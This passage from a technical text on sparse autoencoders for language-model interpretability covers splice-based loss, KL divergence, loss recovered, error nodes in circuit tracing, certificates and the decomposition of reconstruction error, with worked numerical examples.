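Suppose the splice raises the loss by 0.20 nats, from 3.00 to 3.20. The increase is easier to judge as perplexity, $e^{L}$, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Perplexity rises from 20.1 to 24.5, or by 22%.

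The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so it can miss changes elsewhere in the prediction. Say the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 and two wrong tokens 0.5 and 0.1. If the splice swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens, the loss is the same as before, although the model now favours a different wrong answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution $P$ from the original run with the distribution $Q$ from the spliced run:

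$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

In this example it is 0.64 nats. Splicing in the reconstruction can lower the loss on some tokens, which offsets increases on others when the change in loss is averaged. KL avoids this cancellation because it is never negative, so a careful evaluation includes both measures.

The effect of a splice also depends on where it is made. A splice in the residual stream replaces everything the model has computed so far, while a splice at an MLP output replaces only that layer's contribution. Even at one type of site, the loss in performance can vary by layer in ways that variance explained does not reveal. In the Qwen3-1.7B SAEs that He and colleagues trained on the residual stream and MLP outputs, the splice preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers and much less in the next three. Results then gradually improved with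 depth. Variance explained was substantial throughout. They suggest that features mix more heavily in those early layers, but they did not test this.

Within a family of similar SAEs, squared error predicts how much the model's loss increases when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that when they held L0 fixed and enlarged the dictionary, this increase and the KL divergence both followed a power law in the squared error. The relation did not hold when they changed the number of active latents after training. It also depended on the SAE's design, and TopK SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than other types at the same squared error.

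### Loss recovered and its baseline

Many papers convert the splice cost into a percentage called loss recovered. They run the model a third time with the activation set to zero and use the resulting loss as the bottom of the scale:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{zero} - L_{spliced}}{L_{zero} - L_{original}}$$

If the zeroed loss in the example is 12.0, the SAE recovers $(12.0 - 3.20)/(12.0 - 3.00)$, or 97.8%. This score looks nearly perfect, even though splicing in the reconstruction raises perplexity by 22%.

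The score is so high because zeroing the residual stream severely damages the model. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, and giving them all equal probability yields a loss of 10.8 nats. The zeroed model's loss of 12.0 is even worse because it assigns high probability to wrong tokens. On this scale, a splice that reduced the model to uniform guessing would still score 13%. If a predictor that ignored context and used only the frequency of each token had a loss of 7.0, it would score 56%. Most of the differences that matter between SAEs therefore fall within the last few points below 100%.

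Scores from different sites also aren't comparable, because zeroing raises the loss by different amounts at each site. If zeroing one MLP output raises the loss only from 3.00 to 3.40, a reconstruction that raises it by 0.20 scores 50% recovered. The damage to the predictions is the same as before, but the score is about half as large. When a paper reports loss recovered but not the increase in loss from the reconstruction, readers can calculate that increase if the paper also gives the original and zeroed losses.

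Gao and colleagues proposed a more informative scale, which measures how much pretraining compute an intact model would need to match the spliced model's loss. This can be estimated because loss falls predictably with training compute within a model family. When they spliced their SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, although the same SAE had recovered 98.2% of the loss on the zeroed scale.

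To see how the conversion works, assume that loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is training compute. Going from 3.00 to 3.20 then corresponds to a compute ratio of

$$\left(\frac{3.00}{3.20}\right)^{1/0.05} \approx 0.28$$

so the splice that recovered 97.8% discards the benefit of about 72% of the training compute. The result depends heavily on the curve. With an exponent of 0.1 in place of 0.05, the same splice would correspond to 52% of the compute. The method also needs a family of models with known training budgets, which few researchers outside the large laboratories have, and a spliced model need not fail on the same text as a smaller one.

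Measuring benchmark accuracy takes less work and doesn't need such a curve. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) spliced SAEs into three models and tested them on multiple-choice questions. With an SAE at layer 12, the accuracy of Gemma-2B (the first-generation model, not Gemma 2 2B) fell from 77.6% to 71.0% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. On HellaSwag, which requires choosing a plausible continuation from four, it fell from 54.7% to 45.5%. GPT-2 lost only one point on each, but it had less room to fall, since its original HellaSwag score was 34.3% and random choice gives 25%.

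### Why a rare direction leaves both averages unchanged

Both variance explained and splice cost are averages over tokens, so something that matters on very few tokens can disappear from them. Take a direction that the model uses on one token in 100,000. Whenever it is active, let its squared size equal $V$, the average variance per token, which makes it as large as everything else in a typical activation. Its contribution to the total variance is still only

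$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\,V = 0.001\%\ \text{of}\ V$$

If an SAE misses this direction entirely, its variance explained falls by 0.001 percentage points. Missing a thousand such directions would lower it by one point.

The loss is hardly more sensitive. Suppose that missing the direction raises the loss by 5 nats on each token where it should be active, which divides the probability of the correct token by almost 150. The average loss over all tokens rises by 0.00005 nats. If the loss rose by the same amount on each of the next hundred tokens as well, the average would still rise by only 0.005, a small fraction of the 0.20 in the example above. An evaluation set of 200,000 tokens contains about two occurrences on average and has a 14% chance of containing none.

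Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal came close to testing this directly in an experiment they ran for a different purpose. They took an SAE with 131,072 latents at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and counted how often each latent was among the 64 strongest over 2.24 million tokens. They then blocked every latent that appeared fewer than 50 times, or less than once per 44,800 tokens. This removed about 17,400 latents that had been in use. In 89% of the 32-token passages in the evaluation set, at least one blocked latent would otherwise have been active. The spliced model's loss rose from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits.

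The change may have been tiny partly because the next strongest latent took each blocked latent's place, repairing some of the damage. Many of the blocked latents may also have been useless. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, but it shows that losing 13% of a dictionary can change the average by only 0.0001 bits.

A better test for a rare property uses text chosen to contain it and measures how much splicing in the reconstruction raises the model's loss on the relevant tokens alone. For example, a few thousand tokens of chemistry are more informative about whether an SAE preserves a model's handling of chemical nomenclature than millions from the general web. This only works for properties that someone has thought to look for.

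### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

The increase in loss from splicing in a reconstruction doesn't show whether an SAE's errors are unusually harmful for their size. In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested this on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. For each token he measured the distance between the activation and its reconstruction, then moved the original activation by the same distance in a random direction. The two substitutes have equal squared error, but the SAE's reconstruction caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence, depending on the layer. The gap persisted when he replaced only one token's activation, so errors accumulating across tokens can't fully explain it. L1 training's tendency to shrink latent values didn't account for it either. Gurnee called the errors pathological and suggested that they are systematic, so reducing squared error further might not make SAEs more faithful.

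The argument depended on what counts as a fair random error. GPT-2 small's activations vary far more along some of their 768 dimensions than along others. A uniformly random direction lies mostly along dimensions where real activations hardly vary, and later layers plausibly respond less to changes there. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) studied the model's sensitivity to directions in general. They used more realistic noise, generating random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They found that moving one real activation towards another changed the output sooner than moving it towards one of these random vectors.

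That comparison had a flaw of its own. Moving an activation $x$ a fraction $a$ of the way towards a target gives

$$x + a\,(x_{target} - x) = (1-a)\,x + a\,x_{target}$$

so the move also erases part of the original. A tenth of the way towards the target, a tenth of everything in $x$ has gone. An SAE's error doesn't have to do this. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore took the difference between two random vectors with realistic covariance, neither of them related to $x$, and used that as the direction. They also tried the difference between two real activations from other tokens. Erasing the original turned out to explain much of the earlier result, and Heimersheim has since added a note to the post saying that he is less confident in it.

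Lee and Heimersheim found the same gap as Gurnee when they used uniform noise. With either of the new baselines, the average KL was generally close to the SAE's, and at layer 6 it was nearly the same for SAEs with a range of L0 values. The agreement varied considerably between layers, and they did not explain why. They also relied on averages, whereas Gurnee had found that many individual reconstructions were no worse than expected and some were very bad.

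Gurnee's measurements therefore hold up, but they no longer show that SAE training produces a special kind of harmful error. Splicing in the reconstruction still degrades the model's predictions by the same amount, whichever noise it is compared with. Matching the realistic baseline also doesn't make the error harmless. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two real activations mixes features from two unrelated contexts. An error as damaging as that difference could well contain information the model uses, and separating the error into linear and nonlinear parts is one way to look for it.

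The dispute also produced a useful control. An evaluator can draw two random vectors from a distribution with the activations' mean and covariance, subtract one from the other, scale the difference to the length of the SAE's error on that token, and splice in the original activation plus this vector. A KL well above the control's would be evidence that the SAE's errors are unusually harmful. The lengths must match because KL does not grow in proportion to length. In Lee and Heimersheim's experiments, KL stayed nearly flat for small perturbations and then climbed, so halving an error can reduce KL by much more or much less than half.

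### Error nodes in a traced computation

The splice test measures the total effect of the error, but explaining a particular answer requires knowing where the error enters. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) wrote each activation as $x = \hat{x} + \epsilon$ and treated $\epsilon$ as a node in the circuit, alongside the latents that make up $\hat{x}$. The sum is exact, so adding these error nodes leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, and the same method measures the influence of both latents and errors.

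They tested this on verb agreement in Pythia-70M, with SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer. Errors made up 1–15% of the variance. For a pair of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", they estimated how much the model's preference between "is" and "are" would change if a node took its value from the other input. They kept the nodes with large effects and set the rest to their average over the task data. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit $C$ is

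$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average preference for the correct verb form, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node at its average. This has the same form as loss recovered, but with a more sensible bottom of the scale, since a model with average values still has general information about the task.

Fewer than 100 nodes were enough to recover most of the model's performance, while recovering half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The comparison favors the SAE circuits, because a single error node in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers that could contain almost anything. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes on the residual stream, performance dropped severely, and adding more latents couldn't restore it. Removing the error nodes on attention and MLP outputs did less harm. *RelP* (2025), which introduced a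 different method for estimating influence, found the same pattern in its own circuits for the task.

However, the errors weren't sufficient by themselves. Removing only a few other nodes from a circuit eliminated the model's performance, even with all the error nodes in place. So the latents identified parts that the model needs for the task, but the model also needed something in the errors.

Readable circuits can account for much less of the behaviour than the best scores suggest. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like…"), Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to annotate by hand. That circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, which means it reproduced about a fifth of the model's performance above the baseline. They plausibly interpret some latents as detecting whether the subject is singular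 or plural, and others as marking the end of the clause and carrying that information to the verb. But this interpretation covers only the small circuit, and some of the circuit's nodes are error terms.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied the same idea to larger models at Anthropic, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP at once gives a "replacement model", which is a much harsher test than a splice at one layer because errors compound. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model built with the largest transcoder (10 million latents) had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test used only prompts where the original model predicted the right token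 with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add back each layer's error and fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run. Adding back the errors guarantees that the output matches the original exactly, however poor the transcoder, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. The evidence has to come from how much of the influence on the output goes through latents rather than errors.

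Two scores measure this. The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens through latents alone. The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs and averages the share that doesn't come from errors, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. (Marks and colleagues use "completeness" for something else, namely how well the model performs after they remove the circuit.)

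Take a graph in which the output gets 80% of its input from latent A and 20% from an error. Latent A gets half of its input from a token and half from another error. Only the path from the token through A to the output is free of errors, and it carries 0.8 × 0.5, so the replacement score is 40%. For completeness, the output has weight 1 and a non-error share of 0.8, and A has weight 0.8 and a share of 0.5:

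$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.8} = 67\%$$

The completeness score is more lenient than the replacement score because it includes the last step of a path if that step is explained, even when the step before it is not. In a deep model, moderate errors at each layer can leave the completeness score high and the replacement score low.

Pruning shrinks the graphs further before anyone reads them. With Anthropic's default settings, it reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the behaviour explained by 20%, but hundreds of nodes often remain. The open-source package *circuit-tracer* builds graphs of this kind, with error nodes, for any model that has suitable transcoders.

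When influence passes through an error node, the graph doesn't show what information was passed on or where it came from, because error nodes in these graphs have no labels and no incoming edges. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model's advice on a loan depends on the applicant's nationality, and finds no latent for nationality in the graph. If a third of the influence comes from error nodes, the auditor can't rule out that dependence. The error is also a fixed vector recorded on one prompt. Suppressing an early latent changes the real model's later activations and would change the errors too, but the graph holds the errors constant. The graph can therefore mispredict the effect of the intervention even if it reproduced the original output perfectly. Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs with such interventions for this reason, and report that the results generally agree with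 the graphs, with some deviations.

Even with a replacement score of 100%, the method could show what information moved from one token to another but not why, because it freezes the attention patterns.

One way to avoid error nodes is to build circuits from neurons instead of a learned dictionary. Neurons are the model's own units, so these circuits have no reconstruction error. However, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Marks and colleagues needed far more neurons than SAE features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) disputes in its title that neuron circuits must be so large. If that holds up across tasks, SAE circuits would lose their main advantage in size, and the choice would depend on whether people can interpret the neurons.

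### A certificate for the spliced model

The measured increase in loss from splicing in the reconstruction applies only to the sample of text used to measure it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal aim for a statement about all text from the same source, with a stated probability of being wrong. Their certificate is an upper limit on the original model's expected loss, calculated from the spliced model's behaviour. They count the certificate as informative if this limit is lower than the loss from giving every token equal probability.

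The first step is to make the loss bounded, since one confident mistake could otherwise dominate the average. They mix the model's prediction half and half with a uniform guess over the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. Two losses on the same passage can then differ by at most $\Delta$, which is about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. (One bit is 0.69 nats.) Next, they run the SAE on a calibration set and collect a pool of all the latents that are ever among the 64 strongest. On separate evaluation text they measure three things:

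- $\hat{R}$, the loss of the spliced model when it may use only latents from the pool;
- $\hat{g}$, the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the spliced model with all latents available;
- $\hat{\eta}$, the fraction of passages that call for a latent outside the pool.

The original model's loss can exceed the spliced model's by no more than the gap between them, and restricting the SAE to the pool changes the loss only on the fraction $\eta$ of passages, by at most $\Delta$ each. Adding an allowance for the finite sample of $N$ passages gives, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

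$$R(M) \le \hat{R} + \hat{g} + \Delta\hat{\eta} + \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2N}}\left(2\sqrt{\ln\frac{3}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\ln\frac{6}{\delta}}\right)$$

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 passages and 95% confidence, the four terms are 6.21, 0.92, 0.05 and 0.75 bits. They add up to 7.92 bits before rounding, well below the 16.97 bits of a uniform guess. Earlier layers do much worse. The last column of the table gives the limit without the allowance for sampling, which is the lowest value we could reach with more evaluation text.

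| Layer of Llama-3-8B | Loss gap (bits) | Same most likely token | HellaSwag accuracy (63.4% unspliced) | Limit with unlimited text (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 0.8% | 27.3% | 26.29 |
| 12 | 6.84 | 14.7% | 30.6% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 5.45 | 18.1% | 40.3% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 3.45 | 36.2% | 44.1% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 2.61 | 46.6% | 54.1% | 10.72 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 67.0% | 58.2% | 7.17 |

No amount of text would make the certificate informative at layers 4 to 16. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal traced the difference between layers to two causes by measuring how far the spliced run had diverged after each subsequent layer. The early reconstructions were worse, and later computation amplified their errors more. GPT-2 showed little variation between layers, so this isn't a general rule. The experiment also put the Llama SAEs at a disadvantage by allowing 64 active latents, when they had been trained with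 192.

The mathematics is sound, but passing the test means less than the word "certificate" suggests. At layer 20, the spliced model agrees with the original on the most likely token only 36% of the time, yet the certificate is still informative given enough text. To pass, it only has to beat a uniform guess, a baseline nearly as weak as the zeroed activation in loss recovered. The original model's smoothed loss is about 5.3 bits, and the limit includes the splice's damage twice, in both $\hat{R}$ and $\hat{g}$. With a complete pool and unlimited text, a splice could therefore raise the loss by up to about 5.8 bits and still pass, which would multiply the perplexity by more than 50. The loss gap itself is more useful for judging an SAE.

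The certificate limits the loss of the original model. A direct test limits that loss more tightly (5.50 bits in the layer 30 case) without any SAE. The SAE matters to the certificate only because a poor one would make the limit useless. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say explicitly that the result doesn't concern the meaning of individual latents. As a check, they assigned the active latents' values to randomly chosen decoder directions, and the loss gap grew substantially in all three models. This confirms that the learned directions matter for reconstruction, but as they note, a dictionary that nobody could interpret would pass the same check.

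The guarantee assumes that the evaluation passages are independent random draws from the text it is meant to cover. These experiments used 32-token passages of English web text, so the certificates don't extend to code, long conversations or prompts designed to mislead the model. The certificates got weaker but remained informative when the researchers replaced 15% of the tokens at random, and they failed on sequences of entirely random tokens.

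Rare latents affect the certificate far more than they affect the average loss. Blocking the 17,400 rare latents at layer 30 raised the limit from 7.9 to 22.9 bits but raised the measured loss by only 0.0001. The difference arises only because the certificate's formula adds the maximum possible damage for every passage that needs a missing latent. The limit therefore rises when the pool is incomplete, whether or not the missing latents matter.

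## Taking the reconstruction error apart

The splice test measures how much the reconstruction error increases the model's loss. Training a larger SAE, the obvious way to lower that increase, works only if the error consists of features that the dictionary had no room for. If it consists of something else, millions of extra latents may barely reduce it.

### The constant in the scaling law

In 2024 Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on a late layer of GPT-4 and looked for a formula that would predict the FVU from the number of latents $n$ and the number active on each token $k$. They settled on

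$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't contain $n$, so it acts as a floor that extra latents can't lower. For the floor they fitted $\eta = -0.085$ and $\zeta = -1.32$. The values in the first term are $\gamma = -0.042$, $\beta_n = -0.017$, $\beta_k = 0.26$ and $\alpha = -0.50$. With 32 active latents, the formula gives these percentages of variance unexplained:

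| Latents | Shrinking term | Constant term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 22% | 20% | 42% |
| 1 million | 16% | 20% | 36% |
| 16 million | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 5% | 20% | 25% |

Halving the shrinking term takes a dictionary about 70 times as large. Increasing the number of active latents from 32 to 256 lowers the constant term only from 20% to 17%.

Gao and colleagues hadn't expected to need the constant, but it made the formula fit substantially better. They suggested that activations contain structure other than sparse features. In the extreme case this would be unstructured noise, and the error from it would shrink extremely slowly as the dictionary grows.

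The constant is fitted and can't be a true limit. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active latent per token, because it could have a latent for every possible activation. It would then explain all of the variance without revealing anything. The constant describes a plateau over the sizes people can train, and unfinished training can produce a similar plateau. By their estimate, the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge on GPT-4 grows as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so an SAE with 128 times as many latents needs about 23 times as many training tokens.

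In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of formula to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They could estimate the constant at only six layers, because most layers have only two widely available dictionary sizes, and two sizes can't distinguish a slow decline from a fast decline towards a floor. Including the constant changed the results considerably at those six layers. Without it, the exponent for dictionary size ranges from 0.12 to 0.23 across the three that are in Gemma 2 2B, so some layers seem to benefit from larger dictionaries about twice as much as others. With it, all three exponents are between 0.38 and 0.40, and the layers differ mainly in their floors.

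The floors were higher in layers where the activations form more strongly curved surfaces, but three layers per model are too few to establish a pattern. The largest SAEs in the suite were also the furthest from convergence. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the floor would persist as SAE size approaches infinity.

### Predicting the error from the activation

A scaling curve shows how much error remains but not what the error contains. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the error vector directly. They use "dark matter" to mean the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained.

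Their main tool is a linear regression. Suppose an SAE has no latent for some feature, and that the feature has a direction that nothing else uses. The missing part of each activation is then the activation's component along that direction, which a fixed matrix can calculate. So they looked for the matrix $B$ and constant vector $c$ that best predict the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ from the activation:

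$$e_{lin} = Bx + c, \qquad e_{non} = e - e_{lin}$$

They call $e_{lin}$ the linear error and $e_{non}$ the nonlinear error. The nonlinear FVU is the share of the activation's variance that remains unexplained after adding the linear prediction to the SAE's reconstruction:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{nonlinear} = \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - (\hat{x}_t + Bx_t + c)\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

The analysis needs no access to the SAE's training and only modest compute until the last two steps:

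1. Run the model on a few hundred long passages and discard the start of each. Engels and colleagues used 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile and kept only tokens after position 200, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. Dropping early tokens also removes many massive activations, though not in every model.
2. Compute the error for every activation and divide the data into a fitting set and a test set. They fitted on a random 150,000 activations and tested on the other 97,000. The activations have fewer than 5,000 entries, so 150,000 examples are enough to prevent serious overfitting. Keeping each passage entirely in one set is safer than dividing individual tokens at random, because tokens from the same passage have a lot in common.
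3. Fit $B$ and $c$ by least squares, then calculate the two parts of the error and the nonlinear FVU on the test set.
4. Repeat this for several dictionary sizes at the same L0.
5. Train a new SAE on each part of the error, with the same settings for both.
6. Add each part back to the reconstruction separately, splice the result into the model and measure the loss.

Engels and colleagues applied the regressions to 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector. Errors were less predictable for larger dictionaries and higher L0.

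The split matters most when the dictionary grows. Suppose one SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and the linear map predicts half of that error, so the linear and nonlinear parts are each 15% of the variance. A larger SAE leaves 22% unexplained, and the map predicts about a third of its error. All of the improvement comes from the linear part, which falls to about 7%, while the nonlinear part stays at about 15%.

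Engels and colleagues found that, at a fixed L0, nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant across more than an order of magnitude of dictionary size at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the layers with the most SAEs to compare. At four other layers it fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, although those layers had fewer SAEs. For layer 20 they also extrapolated the total error with a power law plus a constant, as Gao and colleagues had done. The extrapolated total levelled off above the nonlinear error, which would mean that some linear error remains at any practical dictionary size.

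A second regression predicts only the squared length of the error, a single number for each token. Engels and colleagues report that it explained 70–95% of the variance in that number, though the layer-by-layer results were much weaker in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, including the token's identity, the number of active latents, the length of the activation and the model's loss, did worse than the full activation, except in the first few layers, where the token's identity alone did better.

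Small and large SAEs largely struggle with the same tokens. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by one fixed number predicted a larger SAE's squared error on that token well. The predictions were less accurate when the two SAEs differed more in size, but they were still good. An analyst can therefore use a small SAE to find text that a larger one would reconstruct badly. A larger SAE may also lower the average error by improving a little on every token, yet still do badly on the tokens the analyst cares about.

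### Do the two parts differ?

A regression will split any vector into a predictable part and a remainder, so Engels and colleagues ran three tests to check whether the split is meaningful.

They first checked how well a linear function of the activation predicts the squared length of each part, because a sum of sparse features should pass this test. Suppose the features have perpendicular unit directions $y_i$, and each is either off or on at a fixed strength $s_i$. The squared length of their sum is then the total of $s_i^2$ over the active features. The dot product of the sum with the fixed vector $a = \sum_i s_i y_i$ gives the same number. Overlapping directions and varying strengths make the prediction less exact. The prediction was almost perfect for the full activation, and notably better for the linear error than for the nonlinear error.

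The next test was to train a separate SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The two parts were about equally large, so neither new SAE had an advantage in scale. After about 100 million tokens, the SAE for the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained and the SAE for the nonlinear error left 59%. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote an explanation for each of 1,000 latents from each SAE and used it to predict where the latent would be active. Its predictions were about five percentage points more accurate for latents from the linear-error SAE.

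These differences are small, and some of them would appear even if the SAE had missed no features. The linear error is the activation multiplied by a matrix, so if the activation is a sum of sparse features, the linear error is one too. For that reason alone, it would pass the length test and be easier to decompose. Both SAEs also did badly. If the linear error consisted mostly of ordinary features without a latent, a dedicated SAE might have explained more than 46% of it.

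For the last test, Engels and colleagues spliced the SAE's reconstruction plus one part of its error into the model, and measured how much this reduced the increase in loss caused by the reconstruction alone. If the reconstruction alone raises the loss by 0.20 nats and adding the linear error reduces the increase to 0.10, the linear error accounts for half of it. Each part reduced the increase roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error may have reduced it slightly more than that. An analyst therefore can't dismiss the nonlinear error as harmless, even though adding latents hardly reduces it in the middle layers.

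### Attempts to shrink the nonlinear error

An SAE's encoder computes latent activations with one matrix multiplication and a threshold, so the activations can be wrong even when the dictionary is good. In the colour example, the encoder found the right two latents but gave them half the right strength. Engels and colleagues therefore kept the decoder directions and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that searches for a good combination of latents separately for each token, using the same number of latents as the encoder. The total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear FVU hardly changed. Gradient pursuit is a greedy search and doesn't always find the best combination, so the encoder may still cause some of the nonlinear error, but it is unlikely to be the main source at that layer.

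They also tried to predict the error from SAE reconstructions of the three vectors that add up to the residual stream: its previous value, the attention output and the MLP output. Linear maps from these reconstructions predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total error. In a circuit, this would let an analyst connect part of an error node to labelled latents, though most of the node would remain unlabelled.

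The SAE's own reconstruction did much better, predicting half of the nonlinear error. This result is less impressive because the nonlinear error, $x - \hat{x} - e_{lin}$, includes the reconstruction with a minus sign.

### What the split cannot establish

Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i\ \text{missing}} w_i y_i}_{\text{features without a latent}} + \ \text{Dense}(x)\ + \underbrace{\sum_{i\ \text{learned}} (w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i)}_{\text{introduced error}}$$

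Here $w_i$ is the strength of a feature on a token, and $\hat{w}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ are the SAE's approximations of its strength and direction. The dense term covers anything in the activation that isn't a sparse sum of directions. They hypothesise that the linear error contains mostly missing features and dense structure, while the nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE's inaccuracies.

To check this, they built artificial activations for which they knew the answer. They used a real SAE's reconstructions as the activations and passed them through the SAE again. They masked latents to simulate missing features, added noise to the input to simulate dense structure, and added noise to the output to simulate introduced error. The regression's estimate of the dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and its estimate of the introduced part had a correlation of 0.90 with the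 output noise.

It failed on a different set of artificial activations, which were sums of directions drawn from 100,000 random ones in 4,000 dimensions. Engels and colleagues removed some of the directions from each sum to simulate missing features and added no noise. The nonlinear error should have been zero, but it rose as they removed more directions, peaked and then fell. They suspect that random directions lack some structure that real ones have.

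Overlap between directions would produce just this curve. Suppose the missing features make up a fraction $f$ of the variance, and both missing and retained features spread evenly over all dimensions. The best linear prediction of the missing part is then $fx$, because no direction belongs to the missing features alone. It leaves

$$f(1-f)$$

of the activation's variance unexplained, which is zero when nothing or everything is missing and largest when half is. At $f = 0.3$, missing features alone would produce a nonlinear FVU of 21%.

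The colour example shows the same effect on a small scale. Suppose a dictionary reproduces red and green perfectly but has no latent for blue, and the inputs are the three single colours and the three pairs, all equally common. The error consists entirely of the missing blue feature, yet the best linear map predicts only 89% of its variance, so the remaining 11% would count as nonlinear error.

Linear error can also arise when nothing is missing. An SAE that returns every activation at 90% of its length has an error of exactly $0.1x$. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, so Engels and colleagues checked whether shrinkage explained the linear error. If it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine of 1. The cosine was about 0.5, so shrinkage isn't the whole explanation.

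The flat nonlinear FVU in the middle layers is better evidence than either regression score. If the nonlinear error came mainly from overlapping features that larger dictionaries learn, it should shrink as the dictionaries grow. In the evenly spread case, reducing $f$ from 0.30 to 0.22 would lower it from 21% to 17%. But features too rare for any of the SAEs to learn would add the same amount of error at every size, and the regression hardly detects them. Suppose a direction is active on one token in 100,000 and is as large as a typical activation when it is active. If it is the only thing missing from a 3,584-dimensional activation with equal variance in every direction, the best linear map predicts only about 3% of the error. For a direction active on one token in 100, it predicts 97%. A large nonlinear error therefore doesn't show that the dictionary has all the features it needs.

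### Features the dictionary had no room for

Models clearly represent some things for which their SAEs have no latent. Claude 3 Sonnet can name all of London's boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their SAE with 34 million latents. If features lack latents because they are rare in the training data, an SAE of the same size trained on a narrow subject should find more of that subject's features, since they would be more common in its data.

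O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, tested this on medical text. They collected about 195,000 medical questions and answers (about 50 million tokens) and trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Their SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs across the range of L0 values, and splicing them into the model degraded its predictions less. Some latents corresponded to narrow medical topics such as infectious mononucleosis or the sense of taste, while the Gemma Scope latents they list for comparison responded to words such as "often" or the articles "a" and "an".

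The linear map also predicted less of the medical SAEs' error, as we would expect if the new latents had taken over features that Gemma Scope left in the linear part. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear, but they also report a higher nonlinear FVU, which is a share of the activation's variance, not of the error. The nonlinear part therefore grew even as the total error fell, so specialised training apparently moved some of the error there instead of removing it.

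The gain in variance explained probably overstates how many features Gemma Scope lacks. All the medical text has the same question, options and answer format, which an SAE can learn to reconstruct without learning any medicine. Training also used 49 million of the roughly 50 million tokens, which leaves little unseen text for a test. And the medical SAEs don't have to represent anything outside medicine, so their success shows that a fixed number of latents can cover a narrow subject better, but not that a larger general dictionary would eventually learn the same features. A specialised SAE may still be the better choice for an auditor who only needs to know about medical advice.

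### Structure that is always present

Some of what a model represents may never be sparse. For example, position in the text is relevant on every token, so a method that penalizes each active latent applies a penalty for representing position on every token. Trained SAEs contain many dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers long suspected that these resulted from a flaw in training.

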